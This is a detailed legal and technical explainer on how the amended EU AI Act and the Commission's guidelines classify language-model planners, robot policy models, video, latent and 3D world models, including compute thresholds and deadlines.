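# General-purpose, robotic and world-model AI under the EU AI Act: classification and evaluation

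## How the AI Act separates AI models from AI systems

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts take effect in stages up to August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed several deadlines and removed machinery, and with it most robots, from the Act's direct requirements for high-risk products.

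The AI Act applies to any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. This rule is in Article 2, which appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Act, it does not cover research, development and prototyping before release, or systems exclusively for military, defence or national security use. A robotics laboratory can therefore train a robot in its own workshop without having duties under the Act.

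Once a product is on the market, its legal treatment depends almost entirely on whether a given rule applies to AI models or to AI systems. A robot usually involves both, and the outcome can differ for each.

### One delivery robot, two sets of rules

An AI model is the trained network itself, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. It becomes usable only when someone builds it into something. Recital 97 of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, gives a user interface as an example of what a model still needs before it becomes a system. (Recitals are the explanatory preamble to an EU law. They guide interpretation but create no duties.)

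An AI system is the working product or service. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines it as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, "that can influence physical or virtual environments". This wording covers both a machine that drives along a pavement and a program that generates a simulated pavement. The definition does not require a system to adapt after deployment, so a robot whose network does not change after sale is still an AI system.

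Suppose company A trains a large language model, a network that reads and writes text, and sells access to it online. Company B makes a small delivery robot. B connects A's model to a microphone, a loudspeaker, a route planner and the robot's motors, so that a shop assistant can tell the robot where to take a parcel and a passer-by can ask it to move aside. A supplies a model, while B supplies a system that contains A's model, probably alongside other networks, such as one that detects pedestrians in camera images.

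Both companies are "providers", the Act's term for the party with most of the duties. Under the definition reproduced by Germany's Federal Network Agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, a provider is a party that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or commissions someone else to develop it, and then markets it under its own name or brand. It makes no difference whether customers pay. The definition also covers a party that puts such a system into service under its own name.

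A's duties come from Chapter V of the Act, which covers general-purpose AI models. These models show significant generality, perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can go into many different systems. If A's model is one of them, A must document it, give B the technical information B needs, follow a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. These duties continue to apply after B installs the model in a system, as Recital 97 makes explicit.

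B's duties depend on what the robot does. If its AI is an ordinary system that talks to people, B must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI. If the same software also decides when the robot brakes for a pedestrian, it may count as high-risk. A delivery robot is ordinarily machinery, so the detailed requirements would then apply through EU machinery law. The amended Article 2(2) limits how much of the Act applies to high-risk systems in such products, but it contains nothing on models, so A's duties apply in either case.

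Two sets of rules can therefore apply to one machine at the same time, and complying with one does not establish compliance with the other. B cannot use A's documentation to prove that the robot is safe in a street. A is also not responsible for B's brakes.

The pedestrian detector is also a model, but a narrow one, and the Act has no chapter of duties for narrow models. The Act regulates it mainly as part of the robot. Whether a network counts as general-purpose therefore matters a great deal to robot makers.

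The model rules usually also apply to a company that doesn't offer its model separately. If B trained its own general-purpose model and sold only finished robots, it would normally be the provider of both the model and the system. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider that builds its model into a system it markets has also placed the model on the market. An exception applies only if the model is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, people's rights are not affected, and the model does not pose systemic risk. A model that controls customers' robots does not qualify because its use is not purely internal.

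The AI Act has no separate legal category for robots. Nor does the European Commission see a need for one for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. It considers the two existing definitions sufficient because an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will usually be an AI system, since it has an interface. The same reasoning applies to a robot, which has sensors and motors where a software agent has a chat window.

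### The Act's categories

The Act's rules for AI systems start with outright bans. Article 5 prohibits practices such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV. It also prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A warehouse robot that read the moods of nearby staff could break that rule, though the exception might cover one that watched for dangerous tiredness. These bans have applied since 2 February 2025. From 2 December 2026 they will extend to systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

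High-risk AI systems are lawful but carry heavy duties. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an independent body to assess the product. The Commission gives AI-based medical software as an example. A system can also be high-risk because of its use in one of the eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III, which include education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Software that filters job applications is one example. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation, provide for human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling the system, the provider must also put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check against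 these requirements.

Article 50 sets lighter duties, which concern transparency. Providers of chatbots and similar systems must let people know they are interacting with AI, and providers of generative systems must mark their output in a machine-readable way. Deployers, meaning those who use a system in their work, must disclose deepfakes. The marking duty covers synthetic video, so it can apply to a product that generates footage of imaginary places, although Article 50 has exceptions. These duties can also apply to high-risk systems.

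Most AI systems fall into none of these groups and, as the Commission notes, face no additional obligations.

Chapter V covers models and has its own two levels. These are separate from the pyramid often used to illustrate the Act, which has banned practices at the top and harmless systems at the bottom. All providers of general-purpose models must meet the documentation and copyright duties that applied to company A, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of the most advanced models, those with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against intrusion.

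### Why "high-risk" and "systemic risk" are different tests

The two labels sound alike but have little to do with each other. "High-risk" describes a system, and it depends on the product the system belongs to or the use its provider intends. The label concerns harm to the safety or fundamental rights of people the system affects, such as a patient or a job applicant. It does not depend on how powerful the underlying network is.

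The term "systemic risk" applies to general-purpose models. The European Commission defines it as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Its examples include help with chemical or biological attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and escape from human control. The provider's intended use does not determine whether a model poses systemic risk.

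The Act presumes systemic risk when training a general-purpose model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications on numbers with a decimal point. The count covers the whole training effort, whereas a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. A chip that performed 10^15 operations per second would take 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to reach this threshold, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take eleven and a half days. The Commission can exempt a model above the threshold and designate one below it.

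The systemic-risk label for models and the high-risk label for systems apply independently. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP may carry systemic risk while powering a recipe website that is not a high-risk system. A small program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk without containing a general-purpose model. If Company A's language model crossed the threshold, that would not make B's robot high-risk, nor would a dangerous robot make A's model a systemic-risk one.

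Technical progress also affects the two labels differently. Systemic risk is relative to the most advanced models of the day, and the Commission may update the threshold as technology changes. A system's high-risk status depends on its product or use, regardless of advances elsewhere in the field. Physical injury by robots is difficult to classify. Product safety law ordinarily covers such injuries, and they fit the high-risk category when each machine is considered separately. It is harder to determine whether injuries by thousands of robots running the same model could amount to a systemic risk, and a FLOP count cannot settle that question.

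### Who supervises what

Supervision is divided the same way. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose AI models, through the AI Office, one of its departments. National authorities in the member states supervise most AI systems.

The 2026 amendment refined one large exception. The new Article 75(1) also gives the AI Office exclusive authority over an AI system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or companies in the same group, developed both. A company that trains a language model and offers its own chatbot built on it answers to the AI Office for both. The AI Office has the same authority over AI systems within the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU has designated under its Digital Services Act.

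Robots mostly fall outside this exception. Article 75(1) leaves systems related to Annex I products with the national authorities, along with certain systems for critical infrastructure, policing, finance and the courts. Machinery is still in Annex I, since the amendment only moved it from one section of the annex to another. If A and B merged, the AI Office would supervise the merged company's language model and a national authority would supervise its delivery robot. If the robot then misunderstood a spoken instruction and drove into someone, the AI Office could examine the model and the national authority could examine the robot, but neither would have sole charge of the whole machine.

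### When the rules apply

The dates below reflect the 2026 amendment and come mainly from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, which gives the amended text. The difference between Annex I's two sections matters for the last row, because the high-risk requirements apply directly to AI in Section A products, such as medical devices and toys, but not to AI in Section B products, which now include machinery.

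| Date | What applies from that date | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models, including models with systemic risk | Article 113(b) |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement of those duties, including fines; most transparency duties for AI systems | Article 113, general date |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 | Article 111(3) |
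| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III | Article 113(c)(i) |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in products under Annex I, Section A | Article 113(c)(ii) |

Model providers thus had a year in which their duties applied and the Commission could not yet fine them. That year is over.

Several published summaries are misleading on these dates. Guides from before July 2026 give 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 for the two high-risk groups, but EU lawmakers postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* has the new dates but omits the 2027 deadline for older models. That deadline still applies, since the amendment did not change Article 111(3), and the Commission includes it in its answers to frequent questions. The law firm Paul,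 Weiss lists machinery among the products that face the August 2028 deadline, although it notes in the same memo that the Act will not apply directly to machinery. Machinery makers must instead meet corresponding requirements under their own sector's law by that date.

The transition rules are more lenient for older AI systems than for older models. A general-purpose model placed on the market before August 2025 has to comply by August 2027, even if its provider never changes it. A high-risk system already on the market when its requirements start to apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Under Recital 39 of the amendment, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt every later unit of the same type and model. The maker of a surgical robot, which is a medical device and so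 belongs in Section A, could therefore sell its first unit in July 2028 and keep selling the same design for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The exemption would end with the first software update that changed the design significantly.

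## What embodied, spatial and world-model AI are

Embodied AI senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a delivery robot or a factory arm. A world model predicts how an environment will change, often in response to actions. Spatial AI represents, generates or reasons about three-dimensional scenes. A product can fit all three descriptions or only one, because embodiment depends on the machine the AI works through, while the other two terms describe what a network computes.

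A world model can exist entirely in software. For example, a program that generates a playable ski slope on a laptop predicts what the player will see after each turn, but it moves nothing outside the screen. Many robots work without a world model, using a network that converts the current camera image directly into a movement without predicting the result. A network that turns photographs of a kitchen into a 3D scene is spatial AI even if nothing in the scene moves.

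Companies use these terms loosely, so inputs and outputs are a better guide to what a system does than its product name. According to heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, the Google team behind the world model Genie says developers are building very different things under the name "world model". World Labs, for example, uses the name for its product Marble, although Marble gives customers a 3D scene to explore rather than a forecast of events.

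Several of the models below work by predicting tokens. A language model breaks text into tokens, short fragments that each have a number, and repeatedly predicts the next token until the text is complete. A vision-language model does the same but also accepts images, which it first converts into tokens of their own. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

### A language model that plans for a robot

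A language model can direct a robot while producing only text. A current example is Gemini Robotics ER 2 ("ER" stands for embodied reasoning). *Gemini Robotics* (2025) defines embodied reasoning as the ability to connect objects and spatial concepts to the real world, for instance to find the handle of a mug in a camera image. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists text, images, video and audio as inputs and text as the only output. Google DeepMind built the model on Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general language model, and trained it on the Gemini 3.5 datasets plus extra data on embodied reasoning.

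A model's text output can move a robot only if other software acts on it. That software gives the model a list of available commands, carries out any command the model outputs in the right format, and returns the result as new input. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, gives the example of a humanoid robot that must put a watering can into a bin on a shelf. The model, acting as planner, might output "walk to the table" as a first step and leave the leg movements to a separate policy model. The planner then checks the camera images and either issues the next step or repeats the one that failed. Parada describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, the planner can also work out the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one.

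A planner can work without a policy model if the robot already has ordinary control software. The 2025 Gemini Robotics paper describes how Gemini 2.0 controlled robots by writing code, with no additional training on robot movements. The model could also follow the pattern of a few demonstrations included in its input.

The planner keeps the abilities of the language model it is built on. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) reports scores for an earlier version, ER 1.5, on graduate-level science questions and programming exercises as well as the spatial tests. Google DeepMind also describes ER 1.5 as a general-purpose model. This breadth matters for the planner's legal classification.

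### Robot policy models

A robot policy model produces the movements themselves. Researchers often call it a vision-language-action model, or VLA. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the approach to RT-2, a model from July 2023. Google made RT-2 by training a language model that accepts images to output robot actions directly.

The usual inputs are camera images, a written instruction and the current positions of the robot's joints. The output is an "action chunk", a short series of movements that the robot carries out before the network computes the next chunk. In *π0.5* (2025), a paper from the US company Physical Intelligence, a chunk has 50 steps. For an arm with seven joints, that would be 350 numbers. A language model normally outputs tokens from a fixed list, so developers need a way to get from tokens to precise movements.

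One solution is to turn the movements into tokens. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) describes a method called FAST, which does this in two stages. It first uses a discrete cosine transform, also common in image compression, to rewrite each joint's path as a sum of slow and fast waves. Because robots mostly move smoothly, the fast waves contribute little and most of their values round to zero. FAST then assigns a single token to each frequent combination of values, much as text tokenizers do with common letter sequences. The model predicts these tokens, and a decoder reverses both stages to recover the path. The shorter token sequence saves time, but the model still has to produce it one token at a time.

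The other solution is a separate action module, or "action expert". In π0.5 this is a smaller network next to the vision-language model, and Physical Intelligence trains it with a method called flow matching. During training, the software blends a recorded movement with random noise:

x(τ) = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × movement

At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The action expert receives the blend, τ and information from the vision-language model, and learns to predict the difference between the movement and the noise. When the robot is running, the process starts from fresh noise. The action expert predicts the difference, the software adds a fraction of it to the noise, and the action expert predicts again from the result. After about ten rounds, the noise has become a usable path for all 50 steps at once.

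Developers often use both methods. *LabVLA* (2026), which concerns laboratory robots, explains that attaching an action module directly to an ordinary vision-language model makes training unstable because the model has never encountered robot movements. *LabVLA* therefore first trains the model to predict FAST tokens and then adds the action module. π0.5 also uses both FAST tokens and an action expert, and information flows only from the vision-language model to the action expert.

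A separate action module also lets a robot update its movements more often than it interprets the scene. In NVIDIA's GR00T N1, a model with 2.2 billion parameters, the vision-language part runs ten times a second and the action module 120 times, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Generative Physical Artificial Intelligence* (2026). GR00T had reached version 1.7 by July 2026.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, introduced in April 2026 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*), follows the same two-part design. It combines a four-billion-parameter language model from Google's open Gemma 3 family with an 860-million-parameter action expert. The training data are largely recorded robot demonstrations. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that the company labels these recordings by speed and quality, so even failed attempts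 can be used for training.

Customers usually adapt such a model to their own machines. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced an online service that lets customers upload recordings, fine-tune the company's models (train them further on specialised data) and run the resulting model from the cloud. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 runs on the robot itself, and Parada says that adapting it to a new two-armed robot typically takes fewer than 200 examples.

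Policy models differ in whether they can produce language. Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Robotics 1.5* lists both text and actions as outputs. The company's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* lists only actions for that model, even though it was built from Gemma models. A policy model can therefore contain a language model and still give the user no text.

### Interactive video world models

An interactive video world model generates a scene that responds to the user. Google DeepMind announced its latest, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026. The user starts with a text description or an image, moves through the scene, and can type changes as it runs, such as a new character or different weather. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists the output as video with matching sound, including characters' speech.

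The network works in a loop. It takes the frames generated so far and the user's latest action, generates the next frames, and adds them to the history. The previous version, Genie 3, runs at 24 frames per second, which leaves about 42 milliseconds per frame on average. The network doesn't need a stored map of the scene. If the user turns away from a watering can and then back, the can reappears only if the history available to the network still contains enough information about it.

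Ordinary video is hard to use as training data for this purpose because it does not record which buttons anyone pressed. The first Genie worked around this by learning its own set of actions from unlabelled internet videos (*Matrix-Game 4.0*, 2026). One part of the network summarised the change between frames as a short code, and another predicted the next frame from that code and the earlier frames. Similar changes, such as a character stepping left, tend to receive the same code. After training, the user's controls select the codes. Other developers use keyboard and mouse input, which requires recordings of both the video and the controls.

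Small errors can build up because generated frames become input for later ones. Google DeepMind says that visual details in Genie 4 can drift as a simulation gets longer, and that an interaction lasts a few minutes at most. *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026), a paper on a competing model, describes a trade-off between long-term consistency and high-resolution generation in real time.

In Matrix-Game 4.0, a conventional game engine calculates the layout and motion of a scene with crude, blocky objects, and a neural network repaints each frame with realistic materials and lighting. The engine, a program written by people, therefore handles much of the prediction that Genie leaves to neural networks. Genie 4 also relies on other Gemini models, which interpret the user's prompts and plan events in the scene.

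### Latent world models

Predicting every pixel is wasteful when the goal is to control a robot. When an arm pushes a plant pot across a table, the controller needs to predict where the pot will go, but not exactly how each leaf will flutter. A latent world model therefore outputs predicted features, which are lists of numbers that summarise a scene, rather than text or pictures.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 is a prominent example. Its developers first trained an encoder, a network that converts video into features, on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained a second network, the predictor, to predict the features of the hidden parts from the visible ones. The predictor did not have to reproduce the missing pixels.

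*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a second training stage for robot control. The developers kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on video of a robot arm and a record of its movements. This predictor estimates how the features will change if the robot makes a given movement. It needed less than 62 hours of robot video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026), and nobody had to label the tasks or mark which attempts succeeded.

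The user gives the robot its goal as a photograph, for example of a cup on a shelf. The encoder converts both the current camera image and the goal photograph into features. The planning software then looks for the series of movements that makes this distance as small as possible:

distance = | predicted features after the movements − features of the goal photograph |

The search tries many random series of movements, keeps the best, generates new ones close to them, and repeats. The robot carries out only the first movement of the best series. Then the camera takes a new picture and the search starts again, so the robot can correct errors. *RoboJEPA* (2026), a newer project, uses this procedure with the fixed V-JEPA encoder but trains the predictor on a much larger collection of demonstrations from several types of robot.

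V-JEPA 2 cannot answer questions by itself. When its developers connected its encoder to a language model, the combined system could answer questions about videos, using text generated by the language model.

### 3D scene models

A 3D scene model produces a lasting description of a space. World Labs' Marble, generally available since November 2025, generates one from text, images, video or a rough 3D layout. Users can export the result as Gaussian splats, meshes or videos (World Labs, 2025).

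A Gaussian splat is a small, soft-edged coloured blob with a position, size, orientation and transparency. Graphics software can draw many splats from any viewpoint so that together they look like a continuous scene. Radiance Fields' *World Labs Formally Launches Marble, A Generative World Model* reports that Marble's full-resolution exports contain two million splats. A mesh describes surfaces as connected polygons, which simulators can also use to calculate whether two objects collide.

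This storage is the main practical difference from Genie. Once Marble has placed a watering can behind a door, the can stays in the file even when no one is looking at it. But the file contains no rule for what happens when someone knocks the can over, so a game engine or physics simulator has to supply one.

World Labs had not disclosed Marble's architecture as of the September 2025 preview, according to TechTalks' *World Labs lays out its vision for world models with new Marble model* (2025). Models of this type generally learn from images that show the same places from several viewpoints.

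### How the models work together

Robots that pair a planner with a policy model are already being tested in factories. Google DeepMind released a newer policy model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, in November 2026. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot used it to sort car parts into trays. The planner tracked the workflow while the policy model controlled the arms and hands, according to *谷歌最强 VLA 机器人模型* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

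A robot can also use a world model while it is working. In π0.7, a small second model generates images of what the scene should look like after the next step, and the policy model uses these images as extra input.

More often, world models help before a robot is deployed. NVIDIA's Cosmos models generate videos and simulated scenes for robot training. *NVIDIA Isaac Sim* (2026) describes how they can add rare events and new variations to the output of Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's conventional physics simulator. A developer with a hundred recordings of a robot lifting a box in good light could generate versions with a dim room or a torn box.

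Generated video can also respond to a policy during training. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the resulting image, the policy chooses again, and a reward signal shows which choices worked. DIAMOND trains policies this way, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026). Google DeepMind has used Genie 3 to simulate warehouses in which SIMA, a software agent for virtual worlds, had to find particular objects.

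The same loop can serve as a test environment. The developer stops training the policy, runs it through many generated scenes and counts how often it completes the task, without risking damage to real objects. However, the score is only as reliable as the generated physics. A policy could pass because the simulated cup was easier to hold than a real one.

Some new models fit more than one type. *Cosmos 3* (2026) presents a family of models that handle language, images, video, sound and robot actions in a single architecture, work that otherwise takes several models. G0.7, from the Chinese company Galaxea, combines a world model with a policy model. 杨 (2026), in *星海图新一代具身基础模型G0.7*, reports that G0.7 learns to predict video during training but normally skips this step on the robot. It then computes a chunk of movements in 60 milliseconds, less than a seventh of the time it needs when it generates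 future images first. In the company's own tests with real robots, both modes completed 39 of 75 attempts at unfamiliar tasks. A robot can therefore use skills learned partly through world modelling without predicting images while it works.

### The five kinds compared

Developers publish much more about inputs and outputs than about training computation. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini Robotics ER 2 gives the type of chip but not the number of operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data. π0.7, with a published size of 4.86 billion parameters, would then need about 340 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. That is more than a thousand times the 300 billion tokens that Lee gives for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020.

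| Kind of model and example | Input | Output | Produces language? | Published training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model planner: Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Text, images, video, audio | Text, including commands for other software | Yes | No figure known |
| Robot policy model: π0.7 | Camera images, instructions, usually joint positions | Robot movements | Varies: Gemini Robotics 1.5 also outputs text, On-Device 2 does not | No figure known; about 4.9 billion parameters |
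| Interactive video world model: Genie 4 | Text or an image, then the user's actions and typed changes | Video and sound | As characters' speech and lettering in the scene | No figure known |
| Latent world model: V-JEPA 2 | Video; for robot control, also movements and a goal image | Abstract features | No, unless connected to a language model | No figure known; over a million hours of video |
| 3D scene model: Marble | Text, images, video, rough 3D layouts | Gaussian splats, meshes, videos | No | No figure known |

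## When a model counts as general-purpose, and what follows

Planners, robot policy models, world models and 3D scene models do not all come under the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. The legal definition of a general-purpose AI model, in Article 3(63), is binding but vague. The European Commission's scope guidelines turn that definition into a test with a numerical threshold, which is easier to apply but does not bind anyone outside the Commission.

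### The definition in Article 3(63)

Under Article 3(63), a model is general-purpose if it displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into "a variety of downstream systems or applications".

The definition also mentions training on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervised training, the data already contain the right answers, such as the next word of a text or the hidden part of a video. The phrase "including where" makes this kind of training a typical case rather than a condition, so a robot policy model that learned by copying human demonstrations can also qualify. A model can qualify whether it is supplied as a download, an online service or a network inside a finished robot. Research and prototype models are outside the definition until release, as elsewhere in the Act.

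Many robot models and world models easily meet the condition about downstream systems, since customers can build them into their own machines, games or simulators. The other two conditions are harder to apply, because the Act does not define generality or explain when two tasks are distinct. Folding towels, loading a dishwasher and packing boxes are three jobs to a robot's owner, but an engineer could call them one task, moving objects by hand. The Act also does not define what counts as performing a task "competently", so it is unclear whether Galaxea's G0.7, which succeeded in about half of its attempts at unfamiliar tasks, meets that standard.

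Recitals 97 to 99 help only a little. Recital 97 repeats the conditions about generality and range of tasks without explaining them. The Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models* treats a model as general if people can deploy it for various purposes, which is close to the ordinary sense of the word. Under Recital 98, which is more concrete, a model should count as significantly general if it has at least a billion parameters and learned from a great deal of data through large-scale self-supervision. Recital 99 calls large generative models a typical example of general-purpose models, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

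Recitals 98 and 99 support different classifications of a large latent world model. Such a model may well have a billion parameters and have learned from an enormous amount of video by self-supervision, as Recital 98 describes. But it outputs abstract features, so it lacks the flexible content generation described in Recital 99.

### The Commission's test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out an "indicative criterion" in paragraph 17 because, in the Commission's view, nobody can draw up a precise list of the tasks a general-purpose model must perform. The Commission will treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text. Text includes computer code. The guidelines state that only the Court of Justice of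 the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

The Commission's text of the general-purpose guidelines is dated 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 18 July 2026 in one passage and 28 April 2026 in another, which suggests a new version, but the first date is almost certainly a misprint for 18 July 2025, and the note describes the same 10^23 test. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, which lists guidelines as recent as 20 July 2026, also dates the general-purpose guidelines to July 2025 and lists no later edition. The guidelines have a second document number because, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains, formal adoption had to wait for translation into all EU languages. The adopted text, reported as C(2025) 7719, followed in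 November 2025. Paragraphs 17 to 20, which contain the test, have the same numbers in both versions, while later paragraphs have numbers one to three lower in the adopted text.

The Commission chose training compute because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one figure that providers can estimate fairly easily. It calls compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and may later add benchmarks. For language models of the usual design, the guidelines use the rule of thumb already applied to π0.7:

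training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from counting operations. To process one token, the network performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which makes six in total. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens, the result is:

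6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12) = 1.26 × 10^23 FLOP

This model is above the threshold, but training it on 2 trillion tokens would have kept it below, at 8.4 × 10^22. The guidelines also allow an error of 30 per cent in a provider's estimate. A provider that reports 1.26 × 10^23 could therefore have a true figure of about 0.88 × 10^23, so a reported figure near the threshold may not show whether the model exceeds it.

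The formula suits language models better than it suits video generators or networks with a separate action expert. Providers of those models can instead estimate compute from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The guidelines give the example of an image generator with a billion parameters that used 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second. At an assumed 50 per cent utilisation, this comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

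That image generator is one of eight unnamed models that the Commission used to set the threshold. The Commission wanted a figure typical of models with about a billion parameters, in line with Recital 98, and the eight models' training compute ranges from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute, even among these eight. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, while one with 600 million parameters exceeds it because it was trained on 36 trillion. The Commission had proposed a different threshold in its April 2025 consultation, but changed it after dropping several smaller reference models, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research.

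The Commission prefers language because models that generate it can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities" (paragraph 19). Image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but the Commission includes those that work from text because their varied output can serve many distinct tasks.

This claim has some merit, because a model that writes text can also write code, and through code it can control almost any other software, including a robot's. But the guidelines cite no measurements for it, and the criterion doesn't count physical skills, so a policy model that could do every household chore from a spoken request would not meet the criterion if it produced only movements.

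Paragraph 20 allows for such cases. A model that meets the criterion is still not general-purpose if it "exceptionally" lacks generality or can perform only a narrow range of tasks, and one that fails the criterion is general-purpose if it exceptionally has that breadth. The guidelines give several examples of the first exception, such as a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which generates text but performs only one task. They give no example of the second, which would matter most to a maker of broad robot models.

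### Video games and "physical systems"

Two of the Commission's examples of out-of-scope models resemble robotics and world models. One is a network "trained specifically for playing chess or video games", and the other is trained specifically to model weather patterns or physical systems. Each took 10^24 FLOP to train.

The same reasoning applies to both. If the network cannot generate text, speech, or images or video from text, the criterion indicates that it is not general-purpose. If it also can perform only "a narrow set of tasks", that confirms the result.

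The games example barely applies to Genie 4, which generates a world for someone else to play in. It fits a chess program and perhaps a software agent such as SIMA, although an agent that follows written instructions in many worlds is less narrow than the Commission's wording suggests.

"Physical systems" is harder to interpret, since every world model could be said to model one, but a narrow reading is better. "Trained specifically" suggests a network trained on one subject, such as airflow around a wing, and the mention of weather in the same phrase supports this. A world model that learned from a million hours of varied video is hard to describe as trained specifically for anything. The Commission also leaves open that a model of physical systems might do more than narrow tasks, because its remark about those tasks begins with "if".

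That does not bring it into scope, however. The example uses the breadth of its tasks only as confirmation. A broad world model that outputs abstract features still fails the criterion, and to bring it into scope someone would have to show that it is one of paragraph 20's exceptions. The example does not apply to a world model that generates video from text, because it concerns a network that cannot do so.

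A world model's tasks are harder to count. Under the Commission's guidelines at least, there is a good case that a world model that can generate a ski slope, a kitchen and a warehouse is general-purpose, because under paragraph 19 a visual model's wide range of outputs can accommodate a wide range of tasks. One objection is that the model has only one task, predicting the next frame, and that film previews, games and robot training are uses of the result. Article 3(63) gives this some support, since it requires a wide range of tasks and, separately, a variety of downstream systems, so many uses should not automatically count as many tasks. But a language model also has only one training task, predicting the next token, and the Commission does not count its tasks that way.

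### The five kinds of model under the test

| Kind of model and example | Output that the criterion lists? | More than 10^23 FLOP? | General-purpose? | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model planner: Gemini Robotics ER 2 | Yes, text | No figure published; very likely | Yes | Clear |
| Robot policy model: π0.7 | No, robot movements | No figure published; depends on whether the language model's training counts | Probably not | Arguable |
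| Interactive video world model: Genie 4 | Yes, video from text, and speech | No figure published; likely | Probably | Arguable |
| Latent world model: V-JEPA 2 | No, abstract features | No figure published | Probably not | Fairly clear under the guidelines, arguable under Recital 98 |
| 3D scene model: Marble | Doubtful: 3D scenes, with video as an export format | No figure published | Probably not | Arguable |

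The planner is easy to classify as general-purpose because it outputs text and has the breadth of a language model. The Commission's guidelines also treat all of a provider's further development of its own model, from the main training run onwards, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Google DeepMind built Gemini Robotics ER 2 on its own Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the Commission may regard the two as a single model.

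Under this rule, a policy model could count as a later stage of a general-purpose model even if it outputs only movements. This could apply to Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, which Google DeepMind built from Google's own Gemma models, if the Gemma model it used is general-purpose. π0.7 also contains a Gemma model, but Physical Intelligence is a different company from Google, so its position depends on separate rules about fine-tuning another company's model.

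By itself, π0.7 fails the criterion because of its output. It is also unclear whether its training compute reaches the 10^23 FLOP threshold. With 4.86 billion parameters, it would need about 3.4 trillion tokens. Robot demonstrations are unlikely to supply that many, but the earlier training of its language model might supply most of them. For the higher systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the guidelines expressly include the compute used to train reused weights. For the 10^23 threshold, they refer to compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model", so it is arguable whether updates that another company made before the robot training began count.

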